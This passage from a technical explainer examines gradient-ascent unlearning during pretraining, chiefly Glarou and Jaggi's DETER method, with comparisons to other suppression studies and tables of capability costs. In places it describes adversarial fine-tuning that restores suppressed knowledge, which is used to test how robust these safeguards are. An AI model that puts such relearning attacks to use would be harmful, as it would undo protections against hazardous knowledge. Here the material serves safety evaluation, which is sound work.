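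The numbers for maximum entropy come from preliminary experiments by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*. They tried to remove biosecurity knowledge from two larger models, using text that experts had collected for WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They measured general ability on tinyMMLU (a small sample of MMLU), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (trivia questions). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

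| Model | WMDP biosecurity | tinyMMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before | 67.5 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 56.8 |
| Mistral-7B after | 38.8 | 60.0 | 43.1 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B before | 72.8 | 62.5 | 77.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after | 47.1 | 59.1 | 69.0 | 27.0 |

Both models still scored above the 25 per cent that random guessing would get on WMDP, and unlearning had reduced their general ability. Llama lost almost half its TriviaQA score. Zhu and colleagues report that maximum entropy failed to keep the models fluent, and they left it out of their main experiments. RMU did better on Mistral with the same text, lowering the WMDP score to 30.9 per cent and leaving GSM8K at 48.6 and TriviaQA at 55.8.

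The tinyMMLU scores fell by only about four points, even though the models had lost fluency. A damaged model may find it easier to choose between given answers than to write its own, so a stable MMLU score is weak evidence that general ability is intact. The two sets of results can't show which objective does less damage, because Peleg and colleagues removed 25 facts about one event, while Zhu and colleagues tried to remove a whole field.

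### Does the same damage follow in pretraining?

When gradient ascent is applied to a finished model, little counteracts the damage except the retained text that the developer adds. During pretraining, ordinary updates continue between suppression steps and can repair some of the damage. These updates draw on the whole filtered corpus, which is far broader than any retained set used for post-hoc unlearning. If the results on the shuttle disaster apply here, this breadth should help a lot.

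Glarou and Jaggi relied on this repair and dropped the penalty that post-hoc methods usually add to keep the model's predictions on general text close to those of a frozen copy. They tested this choice in a model of 113 million parameters, though with a different suppression objective, which trained the model towards its own early predictions. Without the penalty, single suppression steps raised general loss by 0.09 compared with filtering, and taking two steps in a row raised it by 0.13. Adding the penalty to the pair brought the increase back to 0.09, but each pair then took more than three times as much compute as a single step. In this one small comparison, a single step followed by ordinary training did about as well as a pair of steps with the penalty.

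If a step against medicine harms biology because the two share features, though, a later step that repairs biology through those features also helps medicine. Ordinary training can separate the two only if it finds ways to predict biology that help little with medicine. A large network has much more room to do that than the two-parameter classifier that got stuck, but the post-hoc experiments don't show whether it will.

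Ascent can also be much weaker in pretraining. The descent-ascent loss in the logistic-regression case averages over each set separately, so in the example above each forgotten example counts nine times as much as a retained one. Glarou and Jaggi took one suppression step for every 50 ordinary steps, at five times the learning rate, in all but their largest model. Very roughly, that makes the total push from suppression a tenth as large as that from ordinary training. The last row of the logistic-regression table shows the effect of weaker ascent in the toy case. The common feature hardly moves, while the medical feature goes negative and now has a resting point.

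However, the largest model's roughly 63,000 updates allow about 1,260 suppression steps, compared with the 60 steps in which Wang and colleagues saw Llama-2 deteriorate. The step sizes are not comparable, but if nothing counteracted the suppression updates and they never weakened, their effects would have far longer to accumulate.

The strongest reason to expect damage is Glarou and Jaggi's suspicion that early in training, a network's medical features are not yet distinct from its other features. If so, training would be close to the extreme case above, where every example belongs to one group and ascent cancels the learning from descent. Ascent at a tenth of the strength would cancel only part of that learning, so slower learning is more likely than collapse. If the harm again fell mainly on the shallow layers, it might matter more in pretraining, because the deeper layers are still learning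 to use the shallow layers' output.

Glarou and Jaggi also ran the most direct comparison of unlearning during and after pretraining. They applied gradient ascent on the same medical documents to a finished model of 521 million parameters, replacing the ordinary pretraining steps with a penalty for changing its predictions on general text. Relative to a model trained on unfiltered data, general loss rose by 0.05 and PubMed loss by 0.47. When they applied ascent throughout pretraining instead, the increases were 0.04 and 11.10. Ascent during pretraining therefore damaged medical predictions far more for about the same rise in general loss, so the post-hoc results are a poor guide to the trade-off during pretraining. The two runs also protected general ability in different ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of continued ordinary training.

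## What have other attempts to train against unwanted text found?

Apart from Glarou and Jaggi, few researchers have trained a model against some text while it was still learning from the rest. Those who did wanted to change how the model writes or stop it relying on outdated data, not prevent it from learning a subject. Their results still give some idea of how much training against text harms a model.

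### Penalising unwanted sentences from the start

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives on three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses and phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the PEP8 style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code. All the models had 124 million parameters and trained from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens.

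Filtering dropped the documents with the worst average scores and repeated the others to keep the number of training tokens the same. Conditional training kept every document but put a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, so that a user could later ask for good text by starting with the good marker. Two methods borrowed from reinforcement learning gave more weight to better-rated sentences.

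Only unlikelihood training pushed the model away from the bad sentences. It applied the ordinary loss to acceptable sentences and a weighted unlikelihood loss to every token of the others. The unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability the model gives the token, and the researchers tuned its weight. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced this loss to stop language models from repeating themselves. There, as *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (2021) describes, it lowers the probability of words that have already appeared in the text.

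Korbak and colleagues measured unwanted output by scoring 4,096 samples from each model. They also had another language model write prompts to provoke it, over ten rounds, building on the most successful prompts so far. They measured general ability with LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The table shows the results for unlikelihood training.

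| Task | Unwanted output | Under hostile prompts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | Much lower than after ordinary pretraining | The most robust method by a wide margin | Very low accuracy on LAMBADA |
| Personal information | Only slightly lower | The least robust method | LAMBADA accuracy equal to ordinary pretraining |
| Code style | Only slightly lower | More robust than ordinary pretraining | The lowest HumanEval scores of any method |

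On the first two tasks, the model lost general ability where the suppression worked and kept it otherwise. On the third, it lost ability and gained little. Korbak and colleagues tuned each method separately for each task, so some of the variation may come from different penalty weights.

The form of the loss suggests another reason, though they did not test it. Within a penalised sentence, unlikelihood pushes hardest on the words the model predicts best. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.95 to an "of" in an abusive sentence and 0.01 to an unusual insult in it. Unlikelihood pushes "of" down with a strength of 0.95 and the insult with 0.01, whereas gradient ascent would use strengths of 0.05 and 0.99. Most of a badly formatted line of Python is also correct, predictable code, and the penalty falls on all of it. The digits of a stranger's phone number are hard to predict, so the penalty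 pushes them down only weakly.

If this is right, the damage came partly from penalising whole sentences with a loss that penalises their harmless words most. In that case, the result is a reason to be cautious about unlikelihood training, but it is a poor guide to the effects of gradient ascent.

The other methods had drawbacks too. Korbak and colleagues also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. By that measure, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method in the personal information and code style tasks. However, it closed the gap with ordinary pretraining on one HumanEval measure, which counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts works. The two reinforcement-learning methods greatly reduced ability and brought little benefit. Conditional training did best overall. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to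 0.0011, and its LAMBADA accuracy was slightly higher than that of ordinary pretraining.

Starting early also helped. In the personal-information task, the score is the number of detected items per character. Conditional training throughout pretraining brought it down to 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when Korbak and colleagues trained normally on the first half of the data and then switched, and 0.0023 when they switched for only the last tenth. Methods that reduced unwanted output more also tended to benefit more from starting early.

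### Toxic posts near the end of training

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, used the same unlikelihood loss on a larger model, but only near the end of pretraining. They took a late checkpoint of OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and continued its original training for 1,020 steps (roughly 4 billion tokens). About 5 per cent of those tokens came from Reddit documents that the model's developers had rejected as toxic.

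Toxic documents also contain many harmless sentences. A classifier sorted the added text into 97 million tokens of non-toxic sentences, 81 million of possibly toxic ones and 34 million of definitely toxic ones. All the runs that used this text trained normally on the non-toxic sentences and differed only in how they treated the rest.

The table compares their perplexity on text the models were not trained on. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. A value of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Dolma is OLMo's ordinary training corpus.

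| Run | Possibly toxic text | Definitely toxic text | Perplexity on Dolma | Perplexity on non-toxic Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | Absent | Absent | Not given | 18.78 |
| Non-toxic Reddit only | Left out | Left out | 10.82 | 17.19 |
| Ordinary training on everything | Learned | Learned | 10.83 | 17.41 |
| Masked loss | Loss set to zero | Loss set to zero | 10.82 | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood | Learned | Pushed away | 10.83 | 17.91 |

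The last row is best compared with ordinary training on everything, because the two runs differ only in how they train on the definitely toxic sentences. Changing the loss on those sentences, which make up less than 1 per cent of the training tokens, raised perplexity on harmless Reddit posts from 17.41 to 17.91, an increase in loss of about 0.03. The difference is probably real, because each method was run three times and the reported margins of error were 0.16 or less. Perplexity on the broad corpus did not change.

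Harmless Reddit posts are the retained text most similar to the unwanted text. The penalty hurt the model's predictions on these posts but not on the general corpus, as expected from the gradient argument about shared features. The model trained with unlikelihood still predicted the harmless posts better than the original OLMo, which had never trained on the added posts, so the penalty cancelled only part of what the model gained from the harmless sentences.

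Wang, Finlayson and colleagues first tried the penalty on the possibly toxic sentences as well, but it slightly degraded the model. They attribute this to false positives, which did less harm under the masked loss, so they could apply that loss to both groups.

This experiment began with a nearly finished model, which had presumably already formed its features for abusive and ordinary language. It can't show how the same penalty would affect a model still forming them.

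### Suppressing a behaviour and suppressing knowledge

Both of these teams wanted the model to learn from the unwanted text. A model that moderates a forum, for example, may need to recognise insults even if it never writes them. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The classifiers did better with the activations of the unlikelihood model than with those of the model that had learned to imitate toxic posts, even though the unlikelihood model produced less toxic text. Training only on the harmless Reddit sentences brought no such improvement.

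The penalised sentences stay in the text the model reads, and the model still has to predict the harmless sentences that follow. To do that well, it must make sense of the toxic ones. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues showed the same effect with facts in a second experiment on documents about invented entities. They kept the model from learning to produce the entities' names, but it could still answer questions about the entities accurately.

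A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge would consider this result a failure. If the loss pushes the model away from a toxin's name but trains it normally on the description of how the toxin works, the model may learn the mechanism and avoid only the name. Roger's rule, which flips the sign of the loss on harmful tokens and trains normally on the rest, carries this risk whenever the classifier marks too little of a document. Glarou and Jaggi exclude the selected medical documents from ordinary training entirely, which removes the problem for those documents.

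Conditional training fits the purpose even less well. It performed best in Korbak and colleagues' comparison, but it would be close to useless for keeping knowledge out of an open model. The model still learns all the bad text and associates it with a marker, which anyone with the weights can supply. Glarou and Jaggi distinguish their work from that comparison because they want to suppress knowledge and make it harder to acquire later.

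The two goals also call for different tests. A sample of a model's writing can show whether it tends to be abusive, but a test of whether knowledge has been removed should include retraining, because an adversary who wants the knowledge can retrain the model. Korbak and colleagues attacked their models only with prompts. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues trained theirs further on 150,000 examples of following instructions, and the unlikelihood and masked models kept their advantage. However, that training was an ordinary step in building an assistant, not an attempt to restore toxic writing. Neither paper reports a measure like tokens to parity.

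### Outdated proteins

*CoPeP* (Patil, Malviya and colleagues, 2026), a biology benchmark, includes gradient ascent. It uses a protein language model, which learns to fill in hidden amino acids in a protein's sequence much as other models learn to predict words. Such models train on public databases. Each year, researchers add millions of new sequences to these databases, while curators and automated pipelines remove millions of others. Some are removed because they duplicate existing entries, and some because they come from pseudogenes, which are stretches of DNA that resemble genes but do not produce working proteins.

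Patil, Malviya and colleagues trained a 120-million-parameter model on ten yearly releases in turn, from 2015 to 2024, with 100,000 steps for each. At every step of the gradient-ascent run, they drew one batch from the current release and one from the sequences that had been in the previous release but not in this one. They then minimised

L(current) − λ L(removed),

which is gradient difference with the removed sequences as the target. The first release has no predecessor, so the model had about 90,000 steps of ordinary training before the ascent began.

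A second run replaced the correct amino acids in the removed sequences with random tokens and trained the model to predict those. Averaged over many random draws, this is cross-entropy against a uniform target, which is similar to maximum entropy and produces large gradients on confident predictions.

The natural baseline is a model trained on the same releases in sequence with nothing added. Once sequences are removed from the database, this model is no longer trained on them, which is equivalent to giving them a loss of 0. The comparison therefore tests a question similar to the one the 2025 forum thread left open, whether a loss of −L achieves anything that a loss of 0 does not.

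Unlearning did not visibly harm general performance here. Both unlearning runs predicted a validation set of 10,000 well-studied proteins better than the baseline did. On ProteinGym, which tests how well a model ranks the effects of mutations, gradient ascent was one of the two best methods and beat both the baseline and a model trained on all ten years' data at once. Random labelling came first on DGEB, a collection of tasks that test how useful the model's representations are for other purposes.

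The results also suggest that ascent doesn't necessarily make later learning harder. Ascent ran throughout the model's nine releases, and Patil and colleagues report that the continual-training methods generally kept improving on the validation set from year to year.

But their goal was a better protein model, so they did not measure whether it became worse at predicting the removed sequences or how quickly it could relearn them. The ascent term may have been harmless only because it was too weak to suppress anything.

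The removed sequences are also an odd target, because many are errors or duplicates and a model may well improve when it moves away from them. Patil and colleagues found separately that sequences that stay in the database tend to be of higher quality. A model trained only on sequences present in both 2022 and 2024 had 2.5 per cent lower perplexity than one trained on the whole 2024 release, despite using only 64 per cent of the data. Medical text isn't made up of errors and duplicates, so a model that moves away from it can lose something of value.

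I would put little weight on the random-label result as evidence about maximum entropy in text, because proteins use only about 20 amino acids. Uniform guessing therefore has a perplexity of about 20, and the ordinary model's perplexity on the validation set was already about 5.4. A text model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has much further to go from its normal predictions to uniform ones.

### Independent tests from scratch

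Even counting workshop papers and informal posts, Glarou and Jaggi's experiment appears to be the only one that has used gradient ascent or maximum entropy to keep a body of knowledge out of a language model during pretraining from scratch.

The commenter in the 2025 thread who remembered an earlier attempt that disrupted capabilities may have been thinking of Korbak and colleagues' toxicity run, though this is only a guess. The run fits the description fairly well, since it trained a model against unwanted text from the first step and the model did very badly on LAMBADA. There is less support for the commenter's recollection that unlearning also made learning harder. Every run stopped at 3.32 billion tokens, so the final scores can't show whether the toxicity model was permanently damaged or would have caught up with more training.

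## How is gradient ascent combined with ordinary pretraining?

Glarou and Jaggi's method, DETER, applies the two objectives in separate updates rather than adding them together in one loss. It pretrains a model normally on a corpus with the medical documents filtered out, and at regular intervals it performs one gradient ascent update on some of the removed documents.

### The training loop

The developer chooses three numbers: P, the number of ordinary updates between interruptions; S, the number of suppression steps at each interruption; and c, which multiplies the learning rate during those steps. Let L_t be the loss on target-domain text, L_r the loss on retained text and η the current learning rate. With plain gradient descent, the loop would be

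- once every P updates, S times: θ ← θ + cη∇L_t
- at every update: θ ← θ − η∇L_r.

The main runs use P = 50, S = 1 and c = 5, and start suppression at the first update. For the largest model, Glarou and Jaggi lowered c to 3 to keep general performance comparable across model sizes. The counts in the table follow from 20 training tokens per parameter and batches of 327,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Layers | Pretraining tokens | Ordinary updates | Suppression steps | c |
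|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 10 | 2.3 billion | 6,900 | 140 | 5 |
| 224 million | 14 | 4.5 billion | 13,700 | 270 | 5 |
| 521 million | 20 | 10.4 billion | 31,800 | 640 | 5 |
| 1,030 million | 26 | 20.6 billion | 62,900 | 1,260 | 3 |

The learning rate rises over the first 10 per cent of training and then falls gradually to a tenth of its peak. The suppression rate is always c times the learning rate, so the first suppression steps, when the network has learned almost nothing, change the weights very little.

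### Separate optimiser statistics

Both kinds of update depend on earlier gradients as well as the latest one, because optimisers use momentum, a running average of recent gradients. AdamW also keeps a running average of their squared size. If suppression and ordinary training shared these averages, each would distort the other's updates.

If the momentum keeps 95 per cent of its old value at every update, then in a suppression step that follows 50 ordinary ones, the medical gradient has only about a twentieth of the weight in the average. The step would mostly repeat recent ordinary training, at five times the usual learning rate. The medical gradient would then stay in the average and affect roughly the next twenty ordinary updates.

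Glarou and Jaggi therefore keep separate statistics for each objective, so the two affect each other only through the model's weights. In their tests, sharing the statistics did far more damage to the model's biology performance. But with separate statistics and the same 95 per cent momentum, the suppression average covers about 20 suppression steps, which span 1,000 ordinary updates, so part of each suppression update comes from gradients computed on a noticeably earlier version of the model.

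The idea comes from work on finished models. In *DualOptim*, Zhong, Luo and Liu (2025) proved that separate momentum lowers the upper bound on how much the weights vary between runs, if the gradients for forgetting and retaining are almost uncorrelated. In *DualOptim+*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the directions of the updates while a small language model was unlearning invented authors. Consecutive forgetting and retaining updates pointed in similar directions when they shared statistics, as expected from the momentum argument, but were close to unrelated when the statistics were separate. The paper also reports that separating the statistics brought only marginal gains in language models, so the evidence for its value during pretraining is Glarou and Jaggi's own comparison.

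### Why this is gradient difference

If the gradients barely change during one cycle of P ordinary updates and S suppression steps, the whole cycle moves the weights by about

−Pη [∇L_r − (cS/P) ∇L_t].

This is one large step of gradient difference, with a weight of cS/P on the target-domain loss. The weight is 5 × 1/50 = 0.1 in the three smaller models and 0.06 in the largest. DETER applies the two parts of gradient difference one after the other instead of adding them first.

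A weight of 0.1 is low by the standards of post-hoc unlearning. The usual form of gradient difference, given in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), subtracts the average target-domain loss from the average retained loss, which gives a weight of 1. The 0.1 weight is much closer to what Roger's suggestion of flipping the sign of the loss on harmful text would give. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression documents make up 5 per cent of the original corpus, and the retained text makes up 80 per cent. If a developer flipped the sign on those documents wherever they occurred and skipped the other removed text, the weight would be 5/80, or about 0.06. The largest DETER run is therefore roughly the experiment Roger suggested, but with the ascent concentrated in fewer, stronger steps.

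Other methods vary the size and timing of the ascent steps. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) always uses a smaller step size for ascent than for training on retained data, to limit instability. One method in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) runs ascent for two passes over the data to be forgotten, then trains only on the retained data. DETER takes large ascent steps but follows each with 50 ordinary updates to repair the damage.

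The figure of 0.1 is only a guide, because none of the main runs uses plain gradient descent. Glarou and Jaggi train the weight matrices inside the network with Muon, an optimiser that gives each update about the same strength in every direction, and the remaining parameters with AdamW. Both optimisers rescale gradients, so doubling every medical gradient would hardly change the length of the step. DETER is therefore closer to a variant that Bu, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed for finished models in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*. That variant divides each gradient by its length before subtracting one from the other.

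The rescaling also prevents a growing medical gradient from causing ever larger steps, which removes one possible cause of the runaway growth seen in post-hoc unlearning.

The weight is also a poor measure of how far each objective moves the model. Suppose an ordinary update moves the model one unit and a suppression step moves it five. Fifty ordinary updates would move it 50 units if they all went in the same direction, but only about seven if their directions were unrelated, because they would largely cancel. The real distance is probably somewhere in between, so a suppression step may account for much more than a tenth of the model's net movement.

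### Why there is no retain loss

Glarou and Jaggi dropped the retain loss, which penalizes the model for moving away from a frozen copy's predictions on general text. They would have taken the copy just before each interruption. With only one suppression step per interruption (S = 1), the model would still be identical to the copy when that step starts, so the penalty and its gradient would both be zero. The penalty only has an effect from a second consecutive step, where it also needs extra passes through the network.

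Without the penalty, a suppression step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, so one in every 50 adds about 2 per cent to the computation for pretraining. The baselines did not get this extra computation for training on retained text, but a 2 per cent advantage is unlikely to explain much.

The second set of statistics takes extra memory. AdamW stores four numbers for each parameter: its value, its gradient and two running averages. A second pair of averages makes six, an increase of 50 per cent. Muon needs only one average for each parameter in the large matrices, so a second set raises the total from three numbers to four, or 33 per cent. These figures leave out the memory for the network's intermediate results, so the percentage increase in total memory is smaller.

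### Which text the model learns from

Most of the test bed follows *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. It uses medicine because dangerous abilities aren't measurable in models this small. It uses FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, because even models with 1.8 billion parameters learned little medicine from ordinary web text.

The boundary between medicine and biology, the closest retained domain, needs a definition. Glarou and Jaggi count diagnoses, treatments, human anatomy, virology and medical genetics as medicine, but not veterinary science, psychiatry, public health or general biology. They had a language model label 50,000 documents by these rules and used the labels to train a simple classifier, which ranked the corpus from most to least medical. They then made two cuts in the ranking:

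| Cut | Use | Share of selected documents that are medical | Share of all medical documents selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 per cent of tokens | Removed from ordinary training | 45 per cent | 99 per cent |
| Top 5 per cent of tokens | Used for suppression | 94 per cent | 51 per cent |

Suppression uses only about half of the medical documents, so any effect on the other half, or on PubMed articles, must spread from the documents it uses. In the main runs, it also penalises every token in those documents, including words like "of" and "the", although only about 70 per cent of the tokens in such documents are medical.

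If documents are of similar length, both rows of the table imply that roughly 9 per cent of the corpus is medical. Filtering out 99 per cent of that text would still leave about 20 million medical tokens in the largest model's pretraining data.

### The models it is compared with

Every loss is relative to that of an unfiltered model of the same size, trained for the same number of updates. The filtered model shows the effect of document filtering alone, so the difference between it and DETER is the effect of suppression.

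For token filtering, Glarou and Jaggi hid 15 per cent of the corpus because this gave the 113-million-parameter model about the same general loss as suppression. They used the same share for the next two sizes and 20 per cent for the largest. Because c also differs at the largest size, those models were not trained in quite the same way as the others.

RMU, the post-hoc steering method, starts from the finished filtered model. Glarou and Jaggi used it on as many tokens of medical text as suppression had used, about 400 million for the largest model, and paired each medical batch with a batch of retained text of the same size. A penalty kept the model's activations on the retained text close to their original values.

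They searched over the steering strength, the penalty and the learning rate. Among settings with broadly similar retained performance, they kept the one that took the most fine-tuning to undo, even if it raised general loss more than suppression did. This selection favours RMU. They also tried post-hoc gradient ascent and two other methods, but those were easier to undo, so RMU is the main post-hoc comparison.

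### What the measurements mean

Glarou and Jaggi measure knowledge of each subject with two losses. Corpus loss is the ordinary prediction loss on text the model has not seen. Task loss is the average loss per token on the correct answer to a question.

| Subject | Text for corpus loss | Questions for task loss |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | PubMed articles | Three medical question sets and six subjects from MMLU |
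| Biology | Abstracts from bioRxiv, in subjects not close to medicine | Two MMLU subjects |
| General | FineWeb-Edu pages that pass the filter | 46 other MMLU subjects |

In the results, general loss means corpus loss on the FineWeb-Edu pages. An increase of 0.04 raises perplexity by about 4 per cent. The change can also be negative, because a filtered model trains only on retained text and can predict such text slightly better than the unfiltered model.

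Task loss measures how much probability the model gives to the words of the right answer when the prompt contains the question but no answer options. Small models often do no better than chance at choosing between options, so task loss picks up differences that accuracy would miss. It is harder to interpret for gradient ascent, which directly lowers the probability of medical words. A high medical task loss could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or only that it avoids the vocabulary. The biology score uses only 454 questions, so small differences in it deserve little weight.

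The tokens-to-parity measure is meant to distinguish missing knowledge from suppressed vocabulary. Glarou and Jaggi check the model's loss on other PubMed articles after every 40,960 tokens of fine-tuning. For each model, they try a range of learning rates and use the one that reaches parity fastest, because a badly tuned attack would make any defence look stronger than it is.

Glarou and Jaggi also divide each count by the count for the filtered model of the same size. A ratio of 3 means that reaching parity took three times as much fine-tuning as after filtering alone. The filtered models reach parity after only 0.10 to 0.13 million tokens, or about three steps or fewer, so one extra step for them would lower the ratio by roughly a quarter. Glarou and Jaggi reduce this problem by averaging the main results over three fine-tuning runs with the PubMed text in different orders. But they pretrained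 each model only once, so the spread between those runs doesn't measure how much the results would vary if pretraining were repeated with a different random start.

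## How much general ability does suppression cost, and does it slow learning?

In Glarou and Jaggi's main runs, adding suppression to filtering raised a model's loss on general text by 0.03 to 0.06. An increase of 0.06 raises perplexity by about 6 per cent, a small effect compared with that of gradient ascent on finished models, which often made them produce gibberish. The damage was larger on exam questions and on biology, though, and offsetting a 0.06 increase in loss would take a lot of extra training data.

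### The cost on general text

The table gives the change in loss on held-out FineWeb-Edu pages, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Added by suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | −0.03 | +0.02 | 0.05 |
| 224 million | −0.02 | +0.03 | 0.05 |
| 521 million | −0.02 | +0.04 | 0.06 |
| 1,030 million | −0.02 | +0.01 | 0.03 |

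Compared with the unfiltered model, suppression seems to worsen results by only 0.01 to 0.04, but this understates the harm because the suppressed models also benefit from filtering. All models of one size train on the same number of tokens, and about a fifth of the unfiltered model's tokens come from documents that the filter would have removed. A filtered model trains on retained text instead, so it sees about 25 per cent more of the kind of text in this test. The last column isolates the harm from suppression. The unfiltered comparison is still useful to a developer who has not yet decided to filter and wants to know the combined effect of both steps.

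Glarou and Jaggi used a strength of 3 for the largest model instead of 5, so its low figure doesn't show that bigger models lose less general ability. If the figure were proportional to strength, it would have been about 0.05 at a strength of 5, similar to the smaller models.

With only one pretraining run per model, some of these gaps could be chance. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 in final loss across five runs of a 50-million-parameter model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.008 for a 300-million-parameter model trained on only 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the gap between two independent runs is √2 times that of a single run, so it would be about 0.012 even with the larger figure. A gap of 0.03 is then about 2.5 standard deviations, and a gap of 0.06 is about five.

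*Straight to Zero* (2025) reports repeated training runs of a 111-million-parameter model, the closest match to Glarou and Jaggi's smallest, on 20 tokens per parameter. The five runs ended very close together, except when the learning rate was very high and never decayed. In those runs the training loss sometimes spiked, and some models didn't fully recover. Suppressed runs may also vary more than ordinary ones, because suppression steps use three to five times the ordinary learning rate. Still, the cost appears at all four sizes, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between 0.05 and 0.06 is too small to interpret, especially since the published figures are rounded to two decimals.

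### The cost on exam questions

Task loss, measured on the correct answers to exam questions, shows a larger cost. These figures are again relative to the unfiltered model.

| Parameters | General: filtering | General: with suppression | Biology: filtering | Biology: with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +0.03 | +0.10 | +0.49 | +1.01 |
| 224 million | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.30 | +0.73 |
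| 521 million | +0.01 | +0.17 | +0.40 | +0.70 |
| 1,030 million | +0.03 | +0.16 | +0.44 | +0.59 |

Suppression raised the loss on general questions by 0.07 and 0.05 in the two smaller models, and by 0.16 and 0.13 in the two larger ones. An increase of 0.16 means that the model gives each token of a correct answer about 15 per cent less probability than the filtered model does, on a geometric average. The loss on general text didn't jump in this way between the smaller and larger models. In the largest model, suppression and RMU, the post-hoc steering method, both raised the loss on general questions by 0.16, but RMU raised the loss on general text by 0.06 and suppression by only 0.01. Suppression would therefore seem much less harmful than RMU if the two were compared only on general text.

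Task loss also fluctuates from one checkpoint to the next, so Glarou and Jaggi averaged it over four checkpoints from the last 10 per cent of training. The suppressed model with 521 million parameters averaged +0.17 on general questions but scored +0.28 at its final checkpoint. The jump at that size also appears at the final checkpoints, where suppression raised task loss by 0.09, 0.08 and 0.22 in the three smaller models. There was only one pretraining run per size, so the jump could still be peculiar to that run.

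A developer would rather know how many questions a model gets wrong than its loss, but these models are too small for that to be informative. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford tried multiple-choice exams on models below 1.8 billion parameters, but even the unfiltered models were too weak to give a useful signal. At 1.8 billion parameters, after training the models to answer such questions, they found that filtering did not noticeably lower accuracy on general subjects, though token filtering slightly lowered it in biology. There is no equivalent test for suppression, so we don't know whether an extra 0.13 of task loss would lower a larger model's exam score by several marks or not at all.

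### Where the damage falls

Subtracting the filtered model's losses from the suppressed model's shows how much of the damage landed on each subject.

| Parameters | General text | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.52 | 2.55 |
| 224 million | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 2.95 |
| 521 million | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 3.42 |
| 1,030 million | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 2.82 |

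Medical ability falls by far the most. In the largest model, loss on medicine rises by 2.82, which means each token in a correct medical answer gets about a seventeenth of the probability that the filtered model gives it. Loss on biology rises by 0.15, which reduces the probability of each correct token by about 14 per cent.

Suppressing medicine harms biology performance less in larger models. For every unit of loss that suppression adds in medicine, it adds 0.20 in biology in the smallest model, then 0.15, 0.09 and 0.05 as the models grow. The three smallest models used the same suppression strength, so the weaker setting used for the largest doesn't explain the trend. The trend fits the idea that a larger network has more room to represent the two subjects separately. I trust the direction more than the exact ratios, because the biology test is small and gradient ascent may inflate medical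 task loss.

Filtering accounts for about half of the harm to biology in the smallest model (0.49 of the total increase of 1.01) and about three quarters in the largest (0.44 of 0.59). This is unsurprising, because such a broad filter also removes a good deal of biology.

The same questions allow a comparison with the other methods. The figures are increases in biology task loss over the unfiltered model.

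| Method | 113 million | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Token filtering | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 1.01 |
| RMU after filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| Suppression with filtering | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Suppression does the most harm to biology in the smallest model, matches token filtering at 521 million parameters and does clearly less harm in the largest. Part of the improvement in the last column comes from weaker suppression and more aggressive token filtering at that size. The comparison is also a little unfair to RMU, whose settings favour resistance over general ability.

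Losses on ordinary text give a similar ranking, with more detail about biology. Glarou and Jaggi split abstracts from bioRxiv, an archive of biology papers, into eight subjects close to medicine, such as immunology, neuroscience and cancer biology, and 18 others, which would include subjects like ecology or plant biology. At every size, suppression raised the loss more on the subjects close to medicine. Some of this difference is intended, because their definition of medicine includes immunology and neurology, but the eight subjects also include epidemiology, which they wanted the model to keep.

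The ranking does not hold in the smallest model. Compared with the unfiltered model, its loss rose 1.11 times as much on biology abstracts as on PubMed articles, so suppression harmed biology slightly more than medicine, its intended target. Filtering alone was even less selective, with a ratio of 1.29. Larger models seem to be much more selective. In a side experiment with 224 million parameters and the AdamW optimiser, suppression and filtering together raised the loss by 8.11 on PubMed, 2.02 on biology abstracts and 0.09 on general text. The increase on biology was about a quarter of that on PubMed but more than twenty times that on general text, so a small rise in general loss can accompany serious damage in a neighbouring field.

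General loss is also an incomplete measure, because the same classifier filtered the corpus and chose the test pages. Only 45 per cent of the documents it removed were medical. If documents are of similar length, the other 55 per cent make up about 11 per cent of the original corpus. The developer would have liked to keep these pages, but the model never trained on them and the general test leaves them out. Suppression probably harms the model's predictions on such pages more than on pages about, say, medieval history, since the classifier ranked them closer to medicine. The bioRxiv abstracts and the exam questions cover some of this material, as do abstracts from arXiv and philosophy papers from PhilPapers, which Glarou and Jaggi used as further tests of general knowledge.

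### Stronger suppression

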